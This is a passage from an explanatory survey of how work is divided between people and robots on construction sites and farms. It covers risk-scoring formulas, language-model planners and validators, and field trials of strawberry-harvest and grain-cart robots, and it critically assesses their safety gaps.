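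Multiplying the factors can rank a minor injury as more dangerous than a possible death. A minor injury that might well happen to someone continuously exposed scores 10 × 10 × 1, or 100. A remotely possible death that someone faces every day scores 1 × 6 × 15, or 90. A planner that minimises the score would accept the possible death to avoid the minor injury. The risk matrix that Sun and colleagues use has a similar problem. It multiplies likelihood by severity, each from 1 to 5, and assigns zero safety risk to any product up to 6, including the product of 5 for a death that hardly ever happens.

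In the 2025 study, four front-line construction and safety staff and four managers scored the events. They had few accident records to draw on. *Robotics and automation safety risks in construction* (Earnest, Trout and colleagues, 2026) cites one count of 41 robot-related deaths in the United States between 1992 and 2017, and another of 77 robot-related accidents in severe injury reports from 2015 to 2022. Neither count covers construction alone. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* found 369 accidents that injured robot operators in South Korea over about ten years, only 14 of them in services and construction. Scorers must therefore rely largely on judgment to estimate the likelihood of an accident with a trowelling robot. Eight people's opinions are a reasonable start, but a small difference between two plans' danger scores could disappear if eight other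 people did the scoring.

### The formulas and the result

For each step i, the danger to workers has two parts: Dᵢ from ordinary construction work and Rᵢ from the robots. The method minimises their sum over all the steps:

minimise Σ (Dᵢ + Rᵢ)

subject to Σ [(Cf + Cw) × Nw / Hw + Cr × Nr / Hr] ≤ Cmanual

The second line is the cost limit. Cf is the price of the workers' equipment, and Cw, Nw and Hw are the workers' salary, number and working hours. Cr, Nr and Hr are the rent, number and working hours of the robots. Salaries, rents and numbers can differ between steps. Cmanual is the cost of doing the whole job by hand.

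These are costs per hour, so the limit does not account for how long a step lasts. A robot that takes twice as long as another to do the same floor counts as equally expensive if its hourly rent is the same. Wang and colleagues leave working time and quality to later research.

The program tests every combination. With one possible robot for each of the seven steps, there would be at most 2⁷, or 128, plans, which a computer can check almost instantly. The published procedure accepts a plan only if it costs less than manual work, whereas the formula also allows an equal cost. The all-manual plan can't cost less than itself, so the program can never recommend it, even when it is the safest. If no plan with robots is cheaper, the program reports that it has found no solution.

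The baseline is this all-manual job. The text names the winning plan but omits its danger score and cost, as well as the totals for the manual job, so it does not show how much danger the robots remove.

The 2026 paper replaces the exhaustive search with a genetic algorithm, the same type of search as in the vineyard. This makes it practical to plan larger jobs but does not guarantee the best plan. The paper also reports that leaving out inessential robots is critical to a good allocation, which fits the earlier result that left two of the four robots unused. Each robot adds hazards, so a plan should include it only if it removes more danger than it adds.

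### An example with a weight on danger

Many planners combine several aims in a weighted sum. The following example uses the 1976 scales, but all its other numbers are invented.

Suppose Worker 1 can grind a floor by hand in 5 hours, with a danger score of 3 × 6 × 7 = 126. A robot takes 7 hours, with a danger score of 1 × 6 × 7 = 42 for a person near it. The planner minimises hours + w × danger, where w is the weight on danger, so it gives the task to the robot only when w is above about 0.024.

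But worker 2, who had no part in the job before, now has to load the robot, clean it and free it when it jams. Reaching into the machine once a week adds 63 (3 × 3 × 7) to the danger score, and doing so every day adds 126 (3 × 6 × 7).

| Invented plan | Hours | Danger | Total at w = 0.01 | Total at w = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 grinds by hand | 5 | 126 | 6.26 | 11.30 |
| Robot grinds, worker 2 left out of the score | 7 | 42 | 7.42 | 9.10 |
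| Robot grinds, worker 2 frees it weekly | 7 | 105 | 8.05 | 12.25 |
| Robot grinds, worker 2 frees it daily | 7 | 168 | 8.68 | 15.40 |

At a danger weight of 0.05, the robot scores better than the worker only because the planner's calculation leaves out worker 2. With weekly jams, the weight has to exceed about 0.095 for the robot to score better. With daily jams, the robot scores worse at any weight because it is both slower and more dangerous than the worker.

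### A weight or a limit

The weight in this example sets how much extra danger is acceptable to save time. At w = 0.05, saving an hour offsets 20 more points of danger, which could stand for sore hands or for a small chance of a death. A manager under pressure to finish could lower the weight without workers noticing. The 1976 scale also puts a price on death, because it gives a death and $100,000 of damage the same consequence value of 15.

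Wang and colleagues avoid the weighted sum by minimizing danger alone and capping cost at that of manual work. Within that budget, their method never accepts more danger to save money. But the cap is an odd choice for a method meant to reduce danger, because it rules out any plan that costs even slightly more than manual work, however much safer the plan is.

The limit could instead apply to danger, and the planner could look for the cheapest plan within it. Suppose the limit is 70, the level at which Kinney and Wiruth call for correction. Manual grinding scores 126 and fails. The robot with weekly jams passes if the limit applies to each hazard, since the two hazards score 42 and 63. It fails if the limit applies to each person, because worker 2 faces both hazards, for a total of 105. A limit per person suits task allocation better, since an allocator can give one worker several tasks that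 are each acceptable alone.

In the example, no plan meets the limit per person until someone changes how the work is done. If worker 2 cuts the power before reaching into the robot, and this lowers the likelihood from 3 to 0.5, freeing the robot scores 10.5 and the worker's total falls to 52.5. Someone has to look for such a remedy because the limit rules out every plan without one, whereas a weighted sum would have returned a plan anyway.

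Hard limits have drawbacks too. The scores are too rough to justify accepting 69 and rejecting 71, and a planner that only minimises cost does not favour a plan that scores 10 over one that scores 69. A better rule would set a limit for each person and then choose the least dangerous plan the site can afford.

*Multi-robot task allocation for safe planning against stochastic hazard dynamics* (2021) mentions other planning methods for teams of robots, which minimise the worst-case cost or the conditional value at risk, the average cost of the worst few per cent of outcomes. Either would give a rare fatal accident more influence than an average does, though someone would still have to supply the accident's probability.

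### Whether the danger falls or moves

In the example with weekly jams, total danger falls from 126 to 105. If worker 2 is the only person near the robot, worker 1's danger falls from 126 to zero and worker 2's rises from zero to 105. Most of the danger has moved from one worker to the other, but the total shows only a fall of 21. The Chongqing formula would not show this transfer either, because it adds up danger by step, not by worker. Its chosen plan names four workers for the manual steps but nobody to look after the two robots.

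Safety regulators have long recognised worker 2's job. An older directive from OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, describes a new type of employee, the corrective maintenance worker, who stays near a robot to adjust its speed, correct its grip and clear jams. OSHA's technical manual cites Swedish and Japanese studies in which many robot accidents happened during programming, setup and maintenance rather than normal operation. In one accident described in the manual, a worker cleaned the reflector of a light sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor signalled the robot to resume, and the robot struck the worker. These cases come from factories, but there are at least as many reasons to clean a machine working on a concrete floor.

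A robot may reduce the total danger. Earnest and colleagues expect this for some demolition work, where the robot keeps people out of high-risk areas. Whether the danger falls depends on how often people have to approach the robot and whether they can switch it off first. A danger score can capture this only if it includes the work of the person attending the robot.

Like the risk assessment for the excavator, the scores can go out of date when someone reallocates the work. For three of the four Chongqing robots, the listed events include operation by an untrained person, so an accident becomes more likely if someone from the paving crew takes over one of these robots from a trained worker. The new attendant may also keep paving and so face the hazards of both jobs.

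Danger can also depend on what happens nearby. A worker grinding an edge is in more danger if the trowelling robot passes within a metre, which is one of the hazardous events listed for that robot. Scoring each step separately cannot account for this. A factory planner described in *Learning and planning for optimal synergistic human-robot coordination in manufacturing contexts* (2025) learns from earlier runs how pairs of tasks affect each other when a person and a robot do them at the same time. A building site would need a similar record, but its layout may change before there are enough runs to learn from.

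### Use on a building site

Neither method is known to have been used to assign work on a real site. Bright Dream's robots have worked on several construction projects, but the 2025 allocation came from a Python program. Wang and colleagues describe a planned trial on 1,000 square metres of a hospital project in Chongqing, with one robot of each type. The reported results for the 2026 method cover its search for good plans and its use of robots, but include no data on injuries or near misses in a working crew.

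The 2025 method is meant to help a construction team choose which robots to bring in, so its software only suggests plans, which the team can reject before work starts. The program could compute a new plan within seconds during a shift, but scoring would take longer because the eight people would have to agree on new scores.

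## Language models that assign tasks to construction robots

The planners in the last two sections look for the best plan under constraints that people entered in advance. On a building site, news that should change those constraints usually comes as speech or text. A supplier phones to say the ducts will be late, rain stops work outdoors, or the owner asks for a different order of work. *Hybrid LLM-based Intelligent Framework for Robot Task Scheduling* (Saha, Das and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 94 site planning meetings that looked for problems with materials, labour and equipment. An optimiser cannot use this kind of information until someone rewrites it as a constraint.

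Large language models can do the rewriting, and some researchers also let them assign the tasks. The two uses give a model quite different amounts of authority and need different safeguards.

### From a message to a constraint

*Integrating LLMs and Digital Twins for Adaptive Multi-Robot Task Allocation in Construction* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses a language model only as a translator. The system keeps a digital twin, a computer model that is updated as the real site changes. The twin holds the building's design, the location of materials, and the status of each task and robot. A supervisor can check it to see which tasks are waiting, in progress or finished, and can report changes by typing or speaking.

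The language model matches the message to a list of 14 tasks and seven types of robot. It then returns one or more changes in a fixed format that allows only five types of change.

| Type of change | Example | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Order of tasks | painting must come before window installation | T13 before T9 |
| Duration | painting needs more coats and takes 1.5 hours | T13, 1.5 |
| Start time | the wall-drilling worker is an hour late | T6, +1 |
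| Number of robots | a heavy-duty robot with a precise gripper breaks down | R2, −1 |
| Conflict | the same worker has to help with drilling and window frames | T6, T8 |

The software inserts these changes at marked points in the planning program. The language model cannot touch the rest of the code.

### How the solver makes the assignment

The planning program is an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some of the variables must be whole numbers. The variable xᵢᵣ is 1 if robot r works on task i and 0 if it does not. Each task also has a start time tᵢˢ and an end time tᵢᵉ. The program's objective is to

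minimise Cm × maxᵢ tᵢᵉ + Cs × Σ tᵢᵉ + Cr × Σ xᵢᵣ

The first term is the time at which the last task ends, and its weight Cm is much larger than the other two. The remaining terms favour finishing each task early and using fewer robots. Every plan must satisfy these rules:

- If task i depends on task j, then tᵢˢ ≥ tⱼᵉ.
- For every capability k, Σᵣ aₖᵣxᵢᵣ ≥ bₖᵢ, where aₖᵣ is how much of it robot r has and bₖᵢ is how much task i needs.
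- A robot works on only one task at a time.
- Where someone has specified them, tasks stay within their time windows and conflicting tasks do not overlap.

For example, drilling the wall takes half an hour, installing the electrical conduit one hour, wiring two hours and painting one hour. Each task can start only when the previous one is finished, so no plan can take less than 4.5 hours. If the drilling starts an hour late, the minimum rises to 5.5 hours. If the owner also wants the painting done before the windows go in, the half-hour window installation moves to the end and the minimum becomes 6 hours.

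When new information arrives partway through the work, the solver calculates a new plan, with a penalty for each change from the old one. Tasks already started keep their robots and times. This avoids needless disruption, but a message cannot take a robot off a task in progress, so someone would have to stop the robot by other means.

The published design has no step for a person to approve the new plan before it goes to the robots' controllers. After a person supplies new information, the software acts alone, which is the highest of the four grades of decision authority.

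### Accuracy and speed

Deng and colleagues wrote 500 test messages, each containing one to five changes. They counted a message as correct only if the model got every change and every detail right.

| Model | Type of change correct | Details correct | Whole message correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.2% | 97.6% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 98.2% | 93.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 98.9% | 96.1% | 88.8% |
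| GPT-4o mini | 96.2% | 79.3% | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet | 96.5% | 77.9% | 51.4% |
| Claude Haiku | 96.2% | 74.9% | 45.4% |

Even the best model got about 12 of the 500 messages wrong. The weaker models usually recognised the type of change but often got details wrong, such as a duration or the type of robot. Those mistakes are hard to notice because the output still looks valid. All these models are now old, and current ones would probably do better. But the messages were fairly explicit, whereas a foreman on a radio may well say only that "the drill guy's running behind". Deng and colleagues say that vaguer or more informal wording needs further study.

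Across 1,000 scenarios with up to 27 tasks and 15 robots, the solver found the best plan in 0.13 seconds on average and 3.4 seconds at most. Conflicts between tasks raised the maximum to about 24 seconds. Replanning took 0.02 seconds on average. These times exclude the time the language model takes. In one example, workers discover 12 minutes into the job that the structural materials for the ducts will not arrive until minute 30. The new plan has the transport robot move the ducts first and the structural materials afterwards.

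### Where the workers are in the plan

All of this took place in simulation, and the program assigns tasks only to robots. A simulated robot sets a window frame down near the opening, and the frame then jumps onto the wall, because the simulation leaves out the worker who would install it. People affect the plan only by causing delays or limiting which tasks can happen at the same time. In one set of tests, for instance, six tasks could not overlap because they all needed the only available worker.

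In one example from the language model's instructions, the drilling machine has broken down, so someone will drill the wall by hand, which should take two hours. According to the instructions, the correct output is only a new duration for the drilling task. This matters for safety because a person will now spend two hours at the wall, exposed to the drill's dust and noise and to any passing robots. The program records neither the change from robot to person nor these hazards. It also keeps a robot reserved for the drilling, because its capability rule has not changed.

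### A language model that chooses the robot

*Phase-Adaptive LLM Framework with Multi-Stage Validation for Construction Robot Task Allocation* (Kaitha and Yu, 2025) describes LTAA, a system in which a language model assigns 36 tasks, one at a time, to three simulated robots. The tasks are actions such as picking up, pouring and slicing, taken from TEACh, a dataset of household chores. Each robot has a fixed probability of success for each kind of task.

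| Robot | Careful tasks | Dexterous tasks | Heavy tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| Medium | 70% | 60% | 70% |
| Heavy | 50% | 40% | 90% |

In early trials, the model never used the medium robot. Kaitha and Yu therefore added a second aim, an even share of 12 tasks per robot, and increased its weight as the model assigned more tasks. Success has a weight of 80% and balance 20% for the first third of the tasks, 60% and 40% for the middle third, and 40% and 60% for the last. These "phases" depend on how many tasks the model has assigned so far, not on the stage of the building work.

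The model uses the weights as guidance, not as terms in a formula. It is instructed to weigh the options like an experienced project manager and to explain its choice. In one example from the instructions, the light robot has an 82% chance of success and 14 tasks, the medium robot has a 75% chance and 8 tasks, and the medium robot should get the task.

LTAA assigns tasks only to robots, and no new information about the site arrives during the test. The only uncertainty is whether a robot will succeed at its task. Sharing work evenly may reduce wear on the robots, but in a mixed crew the same rule would affect people's fatigue and exposure to hazards, neither of which the system tracks.

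### What the validation measures

After each decision, the software scores the language model's answer from 0 to 1 on eight criteria.

| Criterion | What it checks | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation quality | depth and clarity of the reasoning | 0.20 |
| Success-rate accuracy | whether the stated chance of success is right | 0.20 |
| Trade-off analysis | whether the answer weighs competing aims | 0.15 |
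| Workload awareness | whether it considers how many tasks each robot has | 0.15 |
| Mode compliance | whether it follows the chosen strategy | 0.10 |
| Phase consistency | whether it suits the current phase | 0.10 |
| Logical consistency | whether the reasoning holds together | 0.05 |
| Confidence justification | whether the stated confidence is reasonable | 0.05 |

An answer passes if its weighted total is at least 0.6. If it fails, the model tries again with feedback, up to three times. If every retry fails, the software typically gives the task to the light robot, which is the least capable of the three robots for heavy tasks.

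Most of these criteria concern the explanation, so a well-written answer can pass with a serious error. An answer with the wrong success rate and illogical reasoning can still score 0.75 out of 1. None of the criteria concerns danger to people. The instructions include a warning not to assign tasks that create safety risks, but no information about hazards or where people are standing.

In an earlier experiment in the same study, Kaitha and Yu tested validation on a different system, SMART-LLM, in which a language model plans household tasks and writes the robots' code. Without checks, some of the programs did not run. With checks after each stage, all 36 ran, but the robots still completed only 25% to 63% of the tasks, depending on the category. In the two easiest categories, the completion rate was slightly lower than without the checks.

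### Comparison with conventional algorithms

Kaitha and Yu compared LTAA with several conventional methods. A greedy algorithm takes the best immediate option for each task, brute force tries every allocation, and dynamic programming builds a solution from the solutions to smaller problems. Q-learning and deep Q-networks both learn by trial and error, but deep Q-networks use a neural network.

| Method | Success rate |
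|---|---|
| Dynamic programming | 95% |
| Greedy algorithm | 81% |
| Deep Q-network | 77% |
| Brute force | 77% |
| LTAA, headline result | 76% |
| Q-learning | 73% |
| LTAA, phase-adaptive strategy | 69.8% |

The paper's charts compare LTAA only with Q-learning and the deep Q-network. The stated reason is that the other three methods do not model uncertainty. This is a weak reason, since the probabilities are known and can be used to look up the robot most likely to succeed. The headline result is also close to the 75.7% achieved by a different strategy, which gives success a weight of 90% throughout. The phase-adaptive strategy in the paper's title did worse than every conventional method.

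Some of the other figures are puzzling. Brute force should do at least as well as the greedy algorithm, and an expected success rate of 95% is impossible when no robot has more than a 90% chance of success at any task. The tests may have differed slightly between methods. Either way, the results give no reason to prefer a language model when the task is this well defined. The language model takes about four seconds per task, and its advantages are that it needs no training and explains its choices in words.

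### A laboratory test with people

*Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* (Merlo, Lagomarsino and colleagues, 2026) did include people, but the task was a laboratory puzzle. Fourteen students and staff at the Italian Institute of Technology sat across a table from a robot arm and worked with it to assemble 14 tangram pieces into the figures of a person and a tree.

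The software assigns tasks only to the robot, and the person can pick up any available piece. A language model, GPT-5.1, turns spoken requests into scores. A piece scores 0.01 if the person wants the robot to place it, 100 if the person wants to place it and 1 if there is no preference. The software multiplies this score by others, and the robot takes the piece with the lowest product above zero. One of the other scores is zero if the robot must not take the piece, for example because another piece has to go first or the person is already handling it. The product is then zero whatever the person requests, so a spoken request can change the robot's priorities but cannot override these rules.

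The "entropy" in the title measures how unpredictable a signal is. The system uses it to work out from a camera which object a hand is moving and whether the person has put it in the right place. It does not measure uncertainty about the work ahead. The tracking also had only a small test, in which one expert user assembled a single seven-piece figure. It was too slow with 14 pieces, so an experimenter recorded the participants' actions instead.

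Each participant also tried a version in which a screen assigned pieces to both the person and the robot. Twelve of the 14 preferred the free version, one preferred the assigned version and one had no preference. With free choice, people finished sooner, spent less time idle and reported less frustration. They placed 8.7 pieces on average, compared with exactly seven when the software split the work. The language model interpreted every request correctly, including "Finish the left figure, I'll do the right one". Because the free version added both voice requests and freedom of choice, the experiment cannot show which helped more.

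A request made while the robot is moving has no effect until the next assignment. The robot's motion planner also does not account for the person's movements. These limits may be tolerable with light puzzle pieces, but a machine carrying a steel beam would need a separate way to stop immediately.

### Changes that still need people

Construction crews deal with surprises by improvising. Often the foreman works out a new plan and the crew carries it out. *Advancing Improvisation in Human-Robot Construction Collaboration* (Atibila, Kamat and Menassa, 2026) reviews 214 articles and sorts robots into levels by how much they can improvise. Level 0 is manual work without a robot.

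| Level | What the robot can do | What it cannot handle |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Human-controlled execution | follow commands or a fixed program | almost any surprise; it stops and waits |
| 2. Adaptive manipulation | make small corrections, such as moving a brick by millimetres | poor mortar that calls for a different laying pattern |
| 3. Learning from demonstration | vary actions that people have shown it | a changed assembly sequence |
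| 4. Work with a digital building model | spot differences from the design and propose corrections | anything missing from the model, such as a craftsman's unwritten knowledge |
| 5. Shared online knowledge | find solutions from other projects, often with a language model | a situation with no precedent |
| 6. Joint improvisation | develop new solutions with people as work proceeds | still a goal for research |

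Most research is at the lower levels. Atibila and colleagues place planners based on language models at level 5, where people still judge the risks and approve the plans. Deng and colleagues built a system that combines a level 4 building model with a language model, but it handles only five types of change, which is well short of improvisation. It can respond to a late delivery, a sick worker or a broken robot, and to rain if someone says which tasks have to wait.

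Suppose workers open a wall and find a live cable that is not on the drawings. Someone has to isolate it, and everyone else has to stay away. The system cannot add a task or an exclusion zone, so it could at best delay the drilling. The robots would carry on with other work nearby, and the plan would not show the danger.

### What a validator can catch

When a solver assigns the tasks, every plan satisfies the rules in the program, regardless of what the language model produces. If the language model assigns them instead, each plan needs a separate check to provide the same assurance. Saha and colleagues use a second language model for this check. GPT-4 drafts a schedule, and the second model checks the order of tasks, the robots' capabilities, loads and batteries, and the format of the commands. It repairs any errors it finds, in up to three rounds.

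In one simulated test, a robot carried bricks from a store to build a nine-brick wall. The language model's draft plan had the steps in the right order but drained the battery. Checking only the order and format did not fix this, but adding a battery check did. In a second test, the draft left one square of a grid unscanned, and again only a check for that problem caught it. One of the repaired brick plans has the robot reach its charger with exactly 0% charge. The plan passes because the rule forbids only a negative charge, but on a real site a short detour could leave the robot stranded in a walkway.

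The study's formal definition of a valid plan also rules out collisions and entry into no-go zones, but the second model's five checks omit this condition and include the format of the commands instead. The reported tests involved only one robot and no people. A second language model can also miss an error, whereas ordinary code can check rules like these exactly.

The table applies an exact check of this kind to the tasks in the study by Deng and colleagues.

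| Mistake | Would the check catch it? |
|---|---|
| Wiring starts before the conduit is in place | Yes, it breaks a rule about order |
| A painting robot gets the drilling | Yes, the robot lacks the capability |
| A message removes three robots of a type when the site has two | Yes, if the check counts the robots |
| The model records a two-hour delay as one hour | No, both are valid delays |
| The model puts windows before painting when the owner wanted the reverse | No, both orders are possible |
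| A person drills by hand on a robot's route | No, the program has no entry for people |

The third mistake is plausible because one of the examples in the language model's instructions removes three robots of one type, and the tests never include more than two of that type. To guard against the fourth and fifth, the software could show the speaker its interpretation before the solver uses it. This check would take a few seconds and catch many errors, though people tend to accept software's suggestions, as a later section explains.

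Neither design deals with the last mistake, but a language model could help. If someone writes that a worker will drill by hand, the model could infer that a person will be at the wall and add a conflict with any robot task nearby. The solver would then keep them apart. The navigation system CORNAV, described in the first section, already uses a language model in a similar way to close dangerous zones. It makes sense to let the model add restrictions freely, because a false alarm would delay work, while a missed conflict could injure someone.

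The format that Deng and colleagues use lets the language model delete a rule about the order of tasks as easily as it can add one. On a real site, such a rule might require someone to inspect a scaffold before anyone works on it. The solver would accept the deletion and produce a plan that satisfies the remaining rules. Rules that protect people should therefore be in a part of the program that the language model cannot change.

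## Harvest crews served by driverless carriers

The planners in the previous sections ran mostly in simulation, but driverless harvest carriers have worked in real fields. In strawberry fields, small robots have collected full trays from pickers. In grain fields, a driverless tractor pulls a cart alongside a combine harvester that a person drives. In both cases, the main allocation decision is which carrier to send to whom, and when.

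Strawberry pickers work along furrows up to about 100 m long and normally carry each full tray to a collection station at the edge of the field. Peng, Vougioukas and colleagues (2022), in *A strawberry harvest-aiding system with crop-transport collaborative robots*, cite a measurement in which walking took up to 22% of harvest time. A Californian crew has 20 to 40 people, and a robot for each would be expensive, so pickers have to share. But a picker who waits for a shared robot can lose more time than the walk would have taken.

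### Dispatch on request and by prediction

Under dispatch on request, a robot sets off when a picker's tray is full. Suppose the picker is 60 m from the station and walks at 0.8 m/s. Carrying the tray there and walking back takes 150 seconds, plus about 8 seconds to label it and pick up an empty one. A robot travelling at 1.5 m/s arrives in 40 seconds. The picker saves most of the walking time but always waits 40 seconds, no matter how many robots are idle at the station.

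With dispatch by prediction, the software estimates when and where the tray will be full and sends the robot before then. If the estimate is right, the robot arrives just as the picker finishes, so the picker does not have to wait.

*Deterministic predictive dynamic scheduling for crop-transport robots acting as harvesting-aids* (Peng and Vougioukas, 2020) compared the two methods in simulations based on data from a commercial crew, assuming perfect predictions. *Predictive Scheduling of Collaborative Mobile Robots for Improved Crop-transport Logistics* (Peng, 2021) then added realistic prediction errors.

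| Simulated dispatch | Fall in time spent not picking |
|---|---|
| On request, ten or more robots | 64.6% |
| Perfect prediction, ten or more robots | up to 93.7% |
| Uncertain prediction, one robot to three pickers | about 70% |

The last row comes from a different set of runs, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that errors cancel much of the advantage of prediction and that most of the gain comes from having enough robots. With fewer than four robots, the simulated crew lost more time than with none.

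### From a tray's weight to a robot's orders

In the system that Peng and colleagues built at the University of California, Davis, each picker pushes a cart that weighs the tray and records its own position by satellite. The picker presses a button on the cart to request a robot. The software then fits a straight line to the recent weights and extends it to predict when the tray will be full. It fits a second line to the recent positions to estimate the picker's speed along the furrow, and uses that speed and the time remaining to predict where the tray will be full.

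On the first day of the field trial, pickers took an average of 549 seconds to fill a tray and moved about 18 m while doing so. At that rate, a tray that is three-quarters full needs another 137 seconds, and the picker will be 4.5 m further on. A robot 40 seconds away should therefore leave in 97 seconds to arrive as the tray fills. The software makes no predictions until a tray is 70% full, because earlier predictions are less accurate and did not improve the schedule in simulation.

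Each estimate has a margin of error, which was about 30 seconds for filling time in earlier measurements. The scheduler therefore generates 50 possible versions of the next few minutes, with different filling times and walking speeds, and uses a quick rule to make a plan for each. The rule considers the pickers to whom a robot should already be on its way and assigns the first free robot to the one who requires the longest robot trip.

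The scheduler then combines the 50 plans by awarding points. With three requests, first place in a plan earns 2 points, second place 1 and a refusal −1. If picker A comes first in 30 plans and second in 20, A's total is 80. Picker B, with the opposite record, gets 70, so the next robot goes to A. The whole calculation takes about five seconds.

The software can refuse a request when waiting for a robot would probably take the picker longer than walking. It also refuses pickers within 5 m of the end of the row. A yellow light on the cart means a robot will come, and a red one means the picker has to carry the tray. In simulations with 25 pickers, the system needed only four robots to do better than carrying by hand when it could refuse requests. Without refusals, it needed more than seven.

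### The trial near Lompoc

In November 2020 the researchers tested two robots with six professional pickers in a commercial field near Lompoc, California. The robots worked in one session on each of two days.

| | 10 November | 11 November |
|---|---|---|
| Trays harvested with robots | 41 | 24 |
| Average time to fill a tray | 549 s | 895 s |
| Share of time spent picking, trays carried by hand (estimated) | about 77% | 86.2% |
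| Share of time spent picking, with robots | 89.2% | 94.9% |

The paper's summary reports a 60% fall in non-picking time, but its results section reports a fall of more than 50% on the first day and only 33% on the second. The shares in the table fit the summary better. They imply that non-picking time fell from about 160 to 66 seconds per tray (59%) on the first day and from about 143 to 48 seconds (66%) on the second. The 33% is probably the share of non-picking time that remained on the second day.

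By the same figures, a picker would fill about 15% more trays per hour on the first day and 10% more on the second. The gain was larger on the first day because fruit was denser, so trays filled faster and there were more trips to save.

These results cover 65 trays and one crew. Because the same strawberries cannot be picked twice, the researchers estimated the time for carrying by hand from where each tray filled up and each picker's walking speed, which they had measured over only five or six trips per person. The estimate also assumes that people pick equally fast with and without robots, although someone who never walks to the station may tire sooner. The trial had no session in which robots were sent only when pickers requested them, so the researchers could not measure how much of the gain came from prediction.

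### What a wrong estimate costs

If the tray fills before the robot arrives, the picker stands and waits. The researchers told pickers to do this whenever the yellow light was on, so a late robot reduced their picking time. A robot that arrives early is idle and unavailable to other pickers. In the simulation, a picker could also reach the end of the row with a half-full tray, and the robot then returned to the station empty.

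An error in the predicted meeting place can be dangerous because the robots straddle a bed of plants with their wheels in the furrows on either side, so one that goes too far meets the picker in the same furrow. To prevent this, the software aimed for a point 5 m short of the predicted place. Pickers had to go further than predicted to fill their trays where fruit was sparse, and some found the robot blocking their way. They sometimes had a longer walk to the robot where fruit was dense. In a couple of cases the researchers had to stop a robot because it seemed about to run into a picker.

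At the average pace, a 30-second error shifts the meeting place by only about 1 m. A robot that would have reached the picker had used up the whole 5 m, so some predictions must have been much worse than the earlier measurements suggested.

The robot's low weight, about 50 kg, and low speed, 1.5 m/s in the furrows and 0.8 m/s at the edge of the field, also protected the pickers. It had an emergency stop button on its side, and pickers worked with an empty furrow between them. But its listed sensors measured only its own position and motion, and the researchers suggest adding cameras later. With no sensor to detect people, the distance between robot and picker depended on a scheduling estimate that the software had calculated to save time. A mistake in the allocation could therefore lead directly to a collision.

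Inside the furrows, the robots followed their orders without Wi-Fi, so a weak signal did not stop them. But a correction from the server might not reach a robot on its way to the wrong place, in which case someone nearby would have to press the stop button. At the edge of the field, the server used Wi-Fi to prevent collisions between robots. The researchers had no trouble with the connection there but do not describe what a robot would do if the connection failed. They suggest moving collision prevention to the robots themselves.

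### Pay, rest and the pace of picking

Pickers usually earn a piece rate, a fixed amount for each tray or weight of fruit, so they lose money while they wait. A crew can harvest more in total while one member earns less, so Peng and colleagues introduced refusals partly to keep each picker at least as well off as when carrying trays by hand. The rule relies on predicted times, so it protects a picker on average but not on every tray.

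Pickers also keep some control over the timing. A robot comes only after they press a button, and it leaves only when they press another to send it back. Anyone who prefers to walk can choose not to call one. This makes refusing more practical than in the vineyard planner, where declining a task would count as a failure. A picker cannot overrule a red light, but the only consequence is having to carry the tray as before.

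In principle, the software could send robots before pickers request them, because the carts constantly report their weight. UC Davis' *Strawberry Harvesters Get Some Help from New Robot Coworkers* quotes Stavros Vougioukas, who led the project, comparing the idea to an Uber that arrives before the passenger calls it. A robot already waiting with an empty tray might well make a picker hurry, but the trial did not measure this effect.

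Walking also gives pickers a rest from bending. Based on the first day's figures, a picker working a six-hour day would spend about 4 hours 40 minutes picking without robots and 5 hours 20 minutes with them. The extra 40 minutes bring in more fruit and pay, but also mean more stooped work. Pickers can use the button to take a walk at any time, though each walk takes about a minute and a half from picking, which lowers their pay on piece rates. Vougioukas hopes to add a routine that offers people a walk after they have picked for a certain time.

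The evidence on workload is thin. Vougioukas says the workers enjoyed having the robots and were relieved to walk less, but nobody has deployed the system for long, and the trial did not measure fatigue or back strain.

A picker who fills trays twice as fast makes twice as many requests and so may get twice as many robot trips. However, the rule used in the trial gives priority to requests that need long trips, regardless of picking speed. A more exact version minimises the crew's total lost time, which would help slow walkers. The slowest of the six pickers walked at 0.49 m/s and the fastest at 1.02 m/s, so a robot saves the slowest about twice as much walking time over the same distance. The study reports averages for the crew, not each person's number of trips or change in earnings. According to UC Davis, the team is working on a version that would serve slower pickers more often to bring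 their pay closer to that of faster ones.

### Sending pickers to fields

Before pickers can share a robot, a manager has to decide where each of them will pick. Harman and Sklar automate this decision for soft-fruit farms in *Multi-agent task allocation for harvest management* (2022), using two seasons of records from a large commercial farm. Such farms already weigh each tray and scan a barcode that identifies the picker, so the software can calculate how fast each person picks each kind of fruit.

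The method first assigns workers to the fields in turn, where possible giving them fruit they have picked before. It then estimates how long each field will take by dividing the expected yield by the combined speed of its pickers, and moves people from fields that will finish early to those that will finish late.

For example, suppose 20 equally fast pickers start in two groups of ten, and one field would take five hours and the other would take two. Moving four people to the larger field changes the times to about 3.6 and 3.3 hours. Moving a fifth would make the smaller field finish last and widen the gap, so the software stops at four.

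Fairness here means that everyone works for roughly the same time. Fast pickers still earn more in those hours, and the farm has to top up the wages of anyone whose piece-rate earnings fall below the legal minimum. One version of the method also spreads fast and slow pickers across the teams, partly so that slower workers can learn from faster ones. Farm managers reported that this seemed to make teams more satisfied, which is some evidence of fairness, though it comes from managers rather than pickers.

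Some farms pay "runners" by the hour to carry trays for pickers within a field. Harman and Sklar simulated this with software agents that bid for tasks, where the lowest bid is the earliest estimated finish. They found a "sweet spot" in the ratio of runners to pickers, much as Peng and Vougioukas did for robots. With too few runners, pickers wait with full trays, which they cannot put down because customers won't accept muddy fruit. Harman and Sklar designed the method to treat people and robots alike, so a farm could replace a runner with a robot without changing the software. The robot would need the same information about speed, but it would also bring hazards that the method does not cover.

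### Calling a grain cart from the combine

A combine collects grain in a tank. To avoid stopping when the tank is full, the driver empties it on the move through an auger (a tube with a turning screw inside) into a cart that a tractor pulls alongside. Usually a second person drives the tractor. OutRun, a kit from AGCO's PTx Trimble brand, lets the tractor pull the cart without a driver.

PTx Trimble's *OutRun Harvest with Autonomous Technology* (2025) describes how it works.

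1. Someone sets the field's boundary and any zones where the tractor must go slowly, then switches the tractor to its driverless mode. The buttons that arm it are on the outside.
2. From the cab of the combine, the driver uses a tablet to send the cart to a waiting point.
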